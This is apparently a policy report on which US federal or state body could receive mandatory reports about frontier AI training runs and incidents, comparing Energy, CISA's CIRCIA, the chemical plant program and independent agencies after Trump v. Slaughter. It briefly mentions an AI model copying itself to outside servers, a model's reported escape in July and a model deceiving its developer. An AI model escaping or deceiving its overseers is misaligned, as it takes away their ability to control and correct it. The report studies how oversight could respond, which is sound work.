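The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. A much broader AI draft from her office includes a title whose section headings match those of the Hawley-Blumenthal program.

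In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune had just said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

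Hawley then called for new AI regulation at a hearing on September 30, putting himself at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December, so it will probably lapse in January.

A new version would probably go to the same committee, which Senator Cantwell is likely to chair. Her framework relies on NIST to set safety standards, and earlier in 2026 she cosponsored a bill to write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who said that testing a model's ability to design nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise. Cantwell therefore seems more likely to give the Energy Department some of the tests than the whole program.

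### What the laboratories can do

Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons and their components for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly autonomous agency within the department.

Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the combined speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 × 10^21 operations per second, on about 230 megawatts. That speed is for low-precision arithmetic, in which chips work faster by using shorter numbers. At 40 percent utilization, the machines would perform 10^26 such operations in about 17 hours. Reaching the same speed with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the earlier examples would take four million H100s, drawing 2,800 megawatts. Electricity gives a fairer comparison, and the department's supercomputers draw about three times as much as the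 example company's 100,000 chips do before cooling.

The department could repeat parts of a developer's training run, which BIS and CAISI could not. It would have to take the computing time from scientists and weapons designers, who already compete for it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that one call for research proposals drew more than 5,000, about two and a half times the department's previous record.

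The staff who run the department's supercomputers may be more useful than the machines themselves. Every day they measure how much of a cluster's theoretical speed real programs achieve, so they would quickly question a company that claimed to reach only 8 percent. They have less experience with frontier models, because the national laboratories train models for science on a smaller scale.

The NNSA can also recognize dangerous answers about nuclear weapons. It began testing Anthropic's models in 2024, and the two later built a filter to tell harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge with the company, so its experts wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see. In preliminary tests the filter sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly, but those conversations were mostly artificial, so the figure is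 a rough guide to how well the filter works with real users. The list is a more useful precedent for a reporting program than the test result, because it let the NNSA explain a secret danger to people without clearances.

Most of the department's new AI money comes through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research using AI. The department is building a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data (Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*). It announced over $320 million for this in December 2025 (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*). By July 2026, the effort included more than 15 agencies and more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

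Genesis should bring the department more chips and more people who understand them. But the purpose of Genesis is scientific discovery, and an unfunded evaluation program would have to compete with it for those chips and people.

### When a report touches on nuclear weapons

A notice that lists chips and planned operations contains no nuclear secrets, so the Atomic Energy Act would not affect it. But if a red-team tester got a model to describe part of a working bomb design, the answer could be Restricted Data from the moment it appeared, even on the company's own unclassified server. Emailing it to the government would spread the secret further.

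The Energy Department could handle such a report from start to finish. Its classification officers could decide whether the answer revealed a secret, its weapons designers could judge whether the design would work, and its security staff could tell the company how to clean its servers. Another agency would need the department's help at each step. The law also exempts Restricted Data from public-records requests and keeps it classified until officials decide otherwise.

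The government holds that the Atomic Energy Act applies even to secrets worked out from public information. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether such a ban is constitutional. A language model trained on public documents could combine information in the same way, and its developer might not recognize the result as secret.

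This special authority covers only a small part of what companies would report. Restricted Data concerns nuclear weapons and materials, so the act would not cover reports on a model's ability to hack or design viruses. Treating reports as Restricted Data could also make them harder to use, because CAISI's testers might need the department's clearances to read them.

### A regulator of its own contractors

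The department owns nuclear sites and hires companies and universities to run them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license most of these sites, so the department writes and enforces the safety rules itself, an arrangement left over from the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1988 it gained the power to fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for each violation, and the limit has since risen with inflation.

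The system depends on contractors to report their own violations. Enforcement staff investigate the serious ones and send the contractor a preliminary notice. The contractor then has 30 days to reply. A contractor that promptly finds and reports its own violation can have the fine cut by up to half. An AI reporting law could copy that reduction, because it would also need companies to admit mistakes that outsiders might never discover.

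The department also sorts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, according to whether an accident could seriously harm people off the site, elsewhere on the site, or only near the accident. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy laboratories and several other agencies write similar levels for AI models within six months, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power, and a given amount of it produces more capable models every year.

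Fines often matter less to a contractor than its fee. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed improperly burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radiation. The department cut the laboratory contractor's fee for that year by about $57 million, or roughly 90 percent. When it later cited the contractor for safety violations, it did not impose a fine because it had already cut the fee. The department could not put the same financial pressure on an AI developer, which does not depend on it for most of its income.

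Outside reviewers have often found the department too lenient. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. In 2008 GAO found that the department's nuclear safety oversight office fell short on independence, technical expertise and enforcement, among other things. GAO has kept the department's contract management on its list of high-risk federal programs since 1990.

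The department has also resisted outside inspectors. In 2018 it issued an order limiting what a federal safety board could see at its weapons sites, and Congress had to strengthen the board's right of access. Congress should consider this history if it wants independent auditors to check how the department handles AI reports.

Energy does have some experience with companies that don't work for it. Makers of refrigerators, air conditioners and many other products must certify that each model meets efficiency standards before they sell it. For decades the department did little about companies that failed to certify, but around 2009 it began enforcing the rule more seriously, often settling these cases quickly for about $8,000. This shows it can run a filing system and issue small, routine fines, but those manufacturers were not also its research partners.

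The department's new program for private reactors is more worrying. In May 2025 President Trump told the department to approve test reactors outside the laboratories, with the goal of having three running by July 4, 2026. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had removed hundreds of pages from its reactor safety and security orders, and had shown the new versions to the companies but not to the public. The department said it was cutting unnecessary regulation. A regulator that shows companies its rules before the public sees them is hard to trust with confidential AI filings, though the old orders may well have been too long.

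### The office that runs surveys

By contrast, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistics office, requires private companies such as refiners and operators of pipelines and power plants to answer its surveys. Refusing can bring fines of more than $10,000 a day. For its weekly petroleum report, companies send in Friday's figures by Monday, and EIA usually publishes the totals on Wednesday. Under the 2024 AI proposal, BIS might not have learned of a new training run for three months.

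EIA also has some protection from political interference. The 1977 law that created the department lets it collect data and publish its statistical reports without other officials' approval. CAISI, which had to stop publishing its assessments in 2026, has no similar protection. But the president can dismiss EIA's administrator, and the agency lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees in 2025.

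The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistical agency, failed in its first attempt to collect data quickly from computing companies. In January 2024 it ordered 82 cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency approval that let it skip the usual public comment period. A mining company and a trade group sued in Texas, and a judge temporarily blocked the survey. Within about a week, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and start again with public comment. A reporting statute could avoid this problem by setting its own procedure for the first filings.

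In March 2026 EIA began voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. Hawley and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it to make annual reporting mandatory. Electricity figures would help officials find large clusters whose owners had not reported them, though the figures alone would not reveal a training run.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) promises respondents to many of its surveys that it will use their answers only for statistics, and a 2002 law makes breaking that promise a felony. The promise encourages honest answers, but it also bars officials from using them to fine a company. EIA could probably run a good census of clusters, perhaps under a different confidentiality rule that let investigators see the filings, but it has no staff to judge red-team results.

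### Partners and overseers

In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations to work on the Genesis Mission (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). FedScoop reported that they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an agreement that only commits the two sides to explore further work together. But their relationship was already closer, because OpenAI had installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos earlier that year.

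A public-private consortium followed in February 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). By July its partners had committed more than $800 million in support, the department announced at the mission's first summit. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the approach as "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government" (GovCIO Media, 2026).

Some of these deals involve machines that a reporting law would cover. Nvidia and Oracle agreed in 2025 to help build a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and industry and government would share the computing time. That cluster would exceed the speed threshold in the 2024 proposal. If the law covered shared machines, the department would be checking reports about a computer at its own laboratory. It has also offered land at four of its sites to companies that want to build data centers,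 so it could become the landlord of a company that has to file reports with it.

The department therefore has a different conflict of interest from Commerce, which helps companies sell abroad. Energy needs their chips and models for its own work, and the companies could replace its business far more easily than it could replace them. If the department accused a partner of filing a false report, the partner could deliver the next system more slowly or become less willing to lend its engineers.

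People who favor the department can reply that its partnerships also teach it about the models, because laboratory scientists who use a model every day learn how it fails. A weapons laboratory that runs a company's model on a classified network also has a strong interest in knowing whether that model deceives its users. Transformer reported that the department's national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies made it attractive to lawmakers considering moving CAISI.

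The last argument is the strongest, but it supports a role in testing more than one in enforcement. A customer wants to find dangerous defects, though it may prefer that the supplier fix them quietly. It has much less interest in penalizing a supplier for late notice of a cluster the customer does not use.

In statements quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley and Blumenthal explained why they wanted the government to test models, but not why they chose Energy. Their bill lets the Secretary decide which part of the department would run the program. One obvious candidate is the office of Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, whose laboratories run many of the department's supercomputers. But Gil also directs the Genesis Mission and has been asking Congress to write it into law, so he would oversee companies whose help he needs.

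The NNSA would be a safer choice for weapons-related reports, because a 1999 law limits which department officials can give its staff orders. The law did not stop the department from dismissing NNSA staff in February 2025. Press reports put the number at about 300, while the department put it below 50. The department reversed most of the dismissals within days. Congress could name the office in the statute and bar anyone who negotiates Genesis partnerships from supervising it, although the Secretary would still be in charge of both the office and the partnerships.

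## Could Homeland Security run it on the model of cyber incident reporting?

The Department of Homeland Security is preparing to run a broader reporting program than any other candidate. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), hundreds of thousands of organizations, from hospitals to power companies, will have to report serious cyberattacks to the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Much of the law would suit AI reporting. But CISA has not yet put the law into effect, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Its previous reporting program, for chemical plants, ended in 2023 because Congress did not renew it.

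### How CIRCIA works

More than three dozen federal rules now require reports of cyberattacks, but most apply to one industry or one kind of data. In May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel, no agency received such reports from all critical infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) ten months later.

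CISA decides by rule which organizations the law covers. The U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* requires it to consider how much harm an attack on an organization could do, how likely an attack is, and whether damage there would disrupt other infrastructure. In April 2024 CISA proposed to cover organizations in 16 sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses, plus some organizations of any size, such as certain hospitals and defense contractors. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would probably cover the large AI developers. These developers may therefore soon have to tell CISA within days if hackers steal a model's weights, whatever Congress decides about reporting training runs.

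An organization has 72 hours to report after it "reasonably believes" that a substantial incident has occurred, such as one that stops its operations or exposes a lot of confidential data. CISA cannot demand the report sooner. An organization that pays a ransom has 24 hours to report the payment. Organizations must also update CISA as they learn more, and under the proposal they must keep logs and other evidence for at least two years.

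If an organization fails to report, the U.S. Code lets CISA increase the pressure in steps:

1. CISA needs a reason to believe that the organization had a reportable incident. A news story or an intelligence report is enough.
2. CISA asks the organization for information.
3. If CISA gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena. The director cannot delegate this power.
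4. If the organization ignores the subpoena, the director can ask the Attorney General to sue.
5. A federal judge can punish continued refusal as contempt of court.

CISA cannot fine anyone for a late report, though it can refer a company to the officials who bar firms from government contracts. It needs the Justice Department and a judge before a company faces any penalty for not reporting. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Poireault (2026), in *US*, that CIRCIA would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority", which seems overstated given these limits.

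The law relies more on protecting companies that report. Their reports are exempt from public-records requests and keep their status as trade secrets. Nobody can use a report as evidence in court or sue a company for filing it. Officials cannot regulate or penalize a company using information they learned only from its report. A company that waits for a subpoena loses these protections, and CISA can pass its answers to prosecutors or regulators. So a company's lawyers have good reason to recommend reporting even though there is no fine.

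### The 2024 proposal and its critics

CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations. They would file 210,525 reports by 2033, or about 25,000 a year once reporting began, according to SecurityWeek. CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government paying the rest. That averages about $12,000 per report, but industry's largest expense is reading the rule to learn what it requires.

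The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* cites an estimate that cybercrime cost the United States over $450 billion in 2024. The program would pay for itself if it prevented about 0.05 percent of those losses. The service also raises the harder question of whether CISA can turn so many reports into useful intelligence.

Many commenters thought the rule covered too many organizations. CISA counted 310,855 of the 316,244 covered organizations as small, as CRN's *CISA* reported. The size limit was meant to exempt small businesses, but the additional categories cover many of them anyway. Commenters also objected to the range of reportable incidents, the short deadlines and the record-keeping, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

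The complaint about duplication is probably the strongest. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility may have to report the same attack to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. About 72,000 defense contractors already report cyberattacks to the Defense Department, according to Poireault. CIRCIA lets a company file once if it already sends another agency similar information on a similar timeline, but only after that agency has signed a report-sharing agreement with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

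### More than a year late

Congress gave CISA until March 15, 2024, to propose a cyber incident reporting rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal about three weeks late, on April 4, and then missed the final deadline in October 2025. An official told CyberScoop that the agency needed time to reduce the burden on industry and fit the rule to other agencies' requirements. CISA set a new target of May 2026 and missed that too, partly because a Homeland Security shutdown disrupted its schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

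CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA does not appear to have published the final rule by early December.

The delay matters because CIRCIA's reporting duties begin only on the dates CISA sets in its final rule. If Congress wrote an AI reporting law the same way in June 2027, and the agency worked at the same pace, the government would still be waiting for its first report in February 2032. A rule for about 15 AI companies should take less time than one for 316,000 organizations. Even so, Congress could avoid the risk of a similar delay by putting the first filing date and a short list of questions in the law.

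### Which parts suit training runs?

CIRCIA's reporting deadline runs from when something goes wrong, so the law has no equivalent of the April 15 notice in the earlier example. Congress could make the deadline run from when a training run passes 10^26 operations. The example company reaches that point around May 30 and would have to report by June 2. The government would learn of the run a month after it began but nearly four months before it ended. That is worse than advance notice but much earlier than the FRONTIER Act would require.

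CISA would also hear from each AI developer far more often than from each organization that CIRCIA covers. At 25,000 reports a year, the average covered organization would file about once every 13 years. A frontier developer would file every quarter, and officials would need to compare each notice with the previous one. The total volume would be much smaller, however. Fifteen developers would send 60 notices a year, fewer than the roughly 68 reports that CISA expects on an average day under CIRCIA. A system that finds patterns in thousands of standard forms would help very little with so few notices, especially since they would be unusual.

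CISA also often has independent evidence of an attack, because ransomware gangs publish their victims' names and customers notice when a service stops working. But people outside the company may not notice a training run until the model comes out.

The protections for companies would mostly transfer well. An explicit exemption from public-records requests is safer than the general exemption for confidential business information. Under CIRCIA, companies that wait for a subpoena lose their protection, and CISA must publish how many information requests and subpoenas it issues each year. Congress could copy both rules. The second would let outsiders see whether the agency used its powers, without revealing anything from the filings. CIRCIA also exempts its reporting requirements from much of the Paperwork Reduction Act, the basis for the lawsuit over the Energy Information Administration's survey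 of cryptocurrency miners.

CIRCIA's ban on using reports to regulate companies would need changes. The law mostly treats a reporting company as the victim of a crime, but an AI developer would be reporting its own decisions. If a developer disclosed that a model had begun copying itself to outside servers, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to shut the model down under the AI Kill Switch Act. A full CIRCIA-style ban could stop the Secretary from acting until the government learned the same thing from another source. Congress could allow emergency action based on a report while still barring fines for problems that a company discloses promptly.

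CIRCIA's list of permitted uses is too narrow as well. Officials may use a report to improve cybersecurity, prevent a specific threat of death or serious harm, or prosecute certain crimes. Studying how quickly AI is advancing, or whether a model could help someone design a virus, would often fall outside the list. The law also requires only "moderate" security for stored reports, the middle of three federal levels. Filings that describe where a company keeps its model weights and how it guards them probably need the highest level.

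CIRCIA's subpoena process would work for obtaining missing information, but would not be enough alone. If CISA asked the example company on June 1 about an unreported run, it could issue a subpoena on June 4. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would then have seven days to appeal to the director. If it refused to comply, a lawsuit could easily outlast the training run, which ends in late September. An AI law would need fines for late reports as well as subpoenas.

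### The chemical plant program

Homeland Security has already run a program much closer to compute reporting. The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing up the plants that held them. A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to file an online survey within 60 days. The department then sorted the most dangerous sites into four risk tiers and told the rest they had no further duties. Sites in the tiers had to write security plans, with stricter standards for higher tiers, and inspectors visited to check them.

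More than 40,000 sites filed surveys over the years, and about 3,200 were in the tiers when the program ended. Congress could sort computing clusters the same way. The owner of every cluster above a modest size would file a short form, and only owners of the largest clusters would have to answer detailed questions or accept inspections.

By the end of 2011, more than four years after the program's rules took effect, the department had not approved a single security plan. GAO estimated in 2013 that reviewing the plans already waiting could take another seven to nine years. The department later sped up its reviews and cleared most of the backlog. An AI program would have far fewer filers, but its staff would have to write technical standards for a new field before they could review any plans.

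The department also failed to check the numbers that companies sent it. In 2015 GAO estimated that 44 percent of sites with a toxic-release risk had misreported how far a dangerous cloud could spread. The department used this distance to assign tiers, and companies had to calculate it themselves, much as an AI developer would calculate its total operations. An agency that accepted a developer's claim of 8 percent utilization without checking it would repeat this mistake.

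Some companies never filed. In April 2013 a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The plant had reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to a state agency, about 1,350 times the amount that required a federal survey, but had not filed the survey. Homeland Security could have found the plant by comparing its list with the state's, and it began making such comparisons after the explosion. For AI, the department could compare its list with records of chip sales, power connections and cloud contracts.

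The program ended because its legal authority had an expiration date. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it for two years. With days left, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the extension quickly in the Senate, and the authority lapsed. Inspectors lost their right to enter plants, and companies no longer had to report new stocks of chemicals. The chemical industry's main trade association had wanted the program to continue. Congress does not appear to have revived the program since.

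An expiration date would force Congress to revisit the reporting threshold, which is useful because 10^26 operations could become meaningless within a few years. When Congress renewed the chemical program in 2014, it fixed some of the program's problems. But an expiration date also lets one senator stop a program that nearly everyone else supports. The seven-year limit in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create this risk. AI developers might push less hard for an extension than the chemical industry did, and a company could postpone a large training run until after the program lapsed.

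Congress could require a review every few years without ending the reporting duty. If sponsors need an expiration date to win votes, they could apply it only to stronger powers such as inspections. They should also decide what happens to old filings. Homeland Security kept the chemical plants' records after it lost the power to collect new ones, and six months later hackers broke into the system that held them.

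### The condition of CISA

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year, after layoffs, buyouts and resignations. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the department had also moved some cybersecurity staff to immigration work. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people to rebuild its core teams, which would replace about a quarter of the staff it lost. They would arrive just as CISA has to start running CIRCIA, so an AI program would compete with a much larger one for the same people.

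The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Geller describes Nick Andersen, its head in September 2026, as acting director. CIRCIA gives the subpoena power to the director alone, and another federal law limits how long an acting official can fill a vacant post. Under a law modeled on CIRCIA, a company could therefore resist a subpoena by arguing that the acting director had no authority to issue it.

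Politico reported that CISA's previous acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in 2025. The documents were not classified, and CISA said he had permission to use the tool for a limited time. Still, an AI developer might well hesitate to send its security plans to an agency whose head had put government documents into a competitor's product.

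President Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, after Krebs publicly rejected claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, and in 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs. Many Republicans also accused CISA of censorship because it had forwarded reports of false election posts to social media companies. In early 2025 the department put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave. After this, CISA officials may be reluctant to send the White House an unwelcome finding about a favored AI company. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also move CISA's staff to other work, and the president can dismiss its director at any time.

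Senator Paul, who blocked the chemical program's extension, later became chairman of the Senate committee that oversees CISA and opposed a simple renewal of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. That law lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. Paul will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control in January, but a single senator can still delay a bill.

Of the subjects in the 2024 BIS proposal, CISA knows the most about how companies protect their model weights. Its specialists investigate break-ins and test other organizations' defenses, so they could tell whether a developer's precautions would stop a capable spy. The June 2026 order also gave CISA a role in testing models' hacking abilities. CISA's network defenders have much less reason to know what share of a cluster's theoretical speed a training run should reach, or whether a red-team test of biological knowledge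 was done well.

CISA does have a few practical advantages. It already receives reports through an online portal, which it upgraded in November, while BIS planned to use ordinary email. The department also sponsors security clearances for employees of critical infrastructure companies, so officials could brief more of a developer's engineers on a classified threat, provided the engineers were US citizens. These advantages support sending CISA reports of stolen weights and other security incidents, but they do little to show that it could judge a training run.

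### California and New York

California sends AI reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. New York's legislature at first made a similar choice. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, sent incident reports to the state's homeland security and emergency services division and to the attorney general. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

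| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts lives at immediate risk | 72 hours |
| Routine filings | Summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | A statement of who owns the company |
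| Who seeks fines | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |

An emergency office is a sensible place to send a warning that a model is causing harm, because it has staff on duty around the clock and can alert police and hospitals. But it has little experience examining companies' routine filings, which New York's financial regulator does every day. The regulator has fined large companies tens of millions of dollars, and it already requires banks to report cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, the same deadlines as CIRCIA's. It can also charge AI developers for the cost of overseeing them, so the new office will depend less on the state budget.

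There is little evidence yet on how well either choice works. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027, and New York's reporting duty has not begun. The best-known dispute so far began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a private watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied it, and California does not appear to have announced any penalty.

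California's office may also receive few reports because the state defines an incident narrowly. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. OpenAI may not have had to tell the state about its model's escape in July, unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

Neither state requires advance notice of a training run. California's quarterly summaries come closest, because they cover models that a company uses internally before release. But a developer has to send a summary only if it has assessed the risks of that use, and it can propose a different schedule.

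## Would a new independent agency be better protected?

BIS, CAISI, the Energy Department and CISA all answer to a cabinet secretary. A new agency outside the departments would not, but it would have very little protection from the president. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy, and its reasoning applies to almost any agency that enforces a law against companies.

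### Five kinds of protection

Congress has used five main protections to make agencies independent. Few agencies ever had all of them, and each is weaker than it was in 2024.

| Protection | Purpose | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal protection | The president needs a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, to dismiss a member | Unconstitutional at the FTC and probably at most other regulators; still in force at the Federal Reserve |
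| Fixed, staggered terms | No president can choose all the members at once | Legal, but the president can end a term early |
| Party balance | One party cannot hold every seat | Legal, but a president can leave the other party's seats empty |
| Own funding | The agency does not depend on yearly budget votes | Legal, but the agency's head can decline the money |
| Freedom from White House review | The agency can issue rules without the president's approval | President Trump ended this for most agencies in February 2025 |

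### From Humphrey to Slaughter

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent. The Court reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to remove officials he can no longer be responsible for.

Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, over policy, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court unanimously sided with the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) because it considered the FTC's work closer to that of a legislature or a court than to the president's. Congress later protected members of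 dozens of agencies in similar terms.

In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court refused to extend the exception to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had a single director with a protected five-year term. The Court struck down the protection 5–4 but kept the bureau. After that, protecting a single director of an AI agency would almost certainly have been unconstitutional, but protection for the members of a commission might still have been upheld.

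That chance largely disappeared with the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim any of the statutory causes for removal. Slaughter sued, and the Court ruled against her 6–3.

Chief Justice Roberts's opinion starts from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He then relies on a 1789 debate in which the First Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of the new departments. Finally, he considers the work of the FTC, which writes binding rules, investigates businesses, decides some cases against them itself, and sues for penalties in federal court. Roberts treats all of this as executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it",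 and overrules anything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

An AI reporting agency would do much the same work. If it set the threshold by rule, demanded the logs behind the example company's implausible claim of 8 percent utilization, and fined the company, it would use the kinds of power that the Court said a president must control.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the early history is much less clear than the majority claims. She predicted "chaos" for lower courts and agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but acknowledged that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that the president could fire their members at will. He also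 acknowledged that a president would probably veto a bill taking the powers back.

If Congress limited the president's power to fire the leaders of a new AI agency, a court would probably strike down that limit and leave the rest of the law standing, as the Supreme Court did with the CFPB. The president would then control an agency that some members of Congress had voted for only because it would be independent of him. To prevent this, Congress could provide that the agency's strongest powers, such as suspending a model, lapse if a court strikes down the limit.

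### Exceptions that might cover a reporting agency

The clearest exception is the Federal Reserve. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook could stay on the Fed's board while she contests her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. On either reading, an AI agency could not use the exception, because the Court bases the Fed's special position on the national banks of the early republic, which presidents did not fully control.

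The Court also left open whether judges on specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection from removal. Congress could send companies' appeals against reporting fines to such a court. This would help a company that officials had singled out, but it would not address cases that officials had quietly dropped.

A new agency might be better protected if it only gathered information. Roberts's opinion repeats an older distinction between the power to sue people and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress legislate. Congress could write the reporting threshold and the questions into the statute, have a protected body receive the answers, and leave all enforcement to the Justice Department. The body's members could at least tell Congress about a worrying report without fearing dismissal.

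This design is risky, though, because forcing companies to answer might itself count as enforcing a law against private parties. The president would also still decide, through the Justice Department, whether a company that refused to file faced any penalty. One test may come from a lawsuit involving the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can only recommend changes. President Trump dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

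*Slaughter* also did not settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under someone the president appoints, from removal. Earlier cases let Congress protect some of them if their duties were limited and they did not make policy. A protected term for CAISI's director, whom the Commerce Secretary supervises, would therefore be somewhat more likely to survive a legal challenge than one for an AI commissioner. The argument for protection would be strongest if the director only tested models and read filings, and weaker if the director could also write rules or impose fines.

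### Control without dismissals

President Trump tightened his control of independent agencies without waiting for the Court. His February 2025 order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, required "so-called independent agencies" to send their significant rules to a White House office before publishing them. It also expanded the White House's power over the agencies' objectives and budgets, according to Orrick's *Executive Order on Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2025). The order exempted the Fed's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks.

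Suppose a new AI commission wanted to lower its reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations because developers had learned to train dangerous models with less compute. It would have to send the rule to the White House office that was still reviewing CISA's cyber reporting rule in November. A company that disliked the change could lobby the White House without having to persuade any commissioners.

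The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) finds parts of *Slaughter* troubling but welcomes its support for presidential oversight of independent agencies' rules. Voters can hold a president responsible for a bad rule more easily than a commissioner, whom few of them could name. That is a good argument for White House review of a threshold that affects a whole industry, but a weaker one for letting the White House influence which company faces hard questions, since voters would never see that decision.

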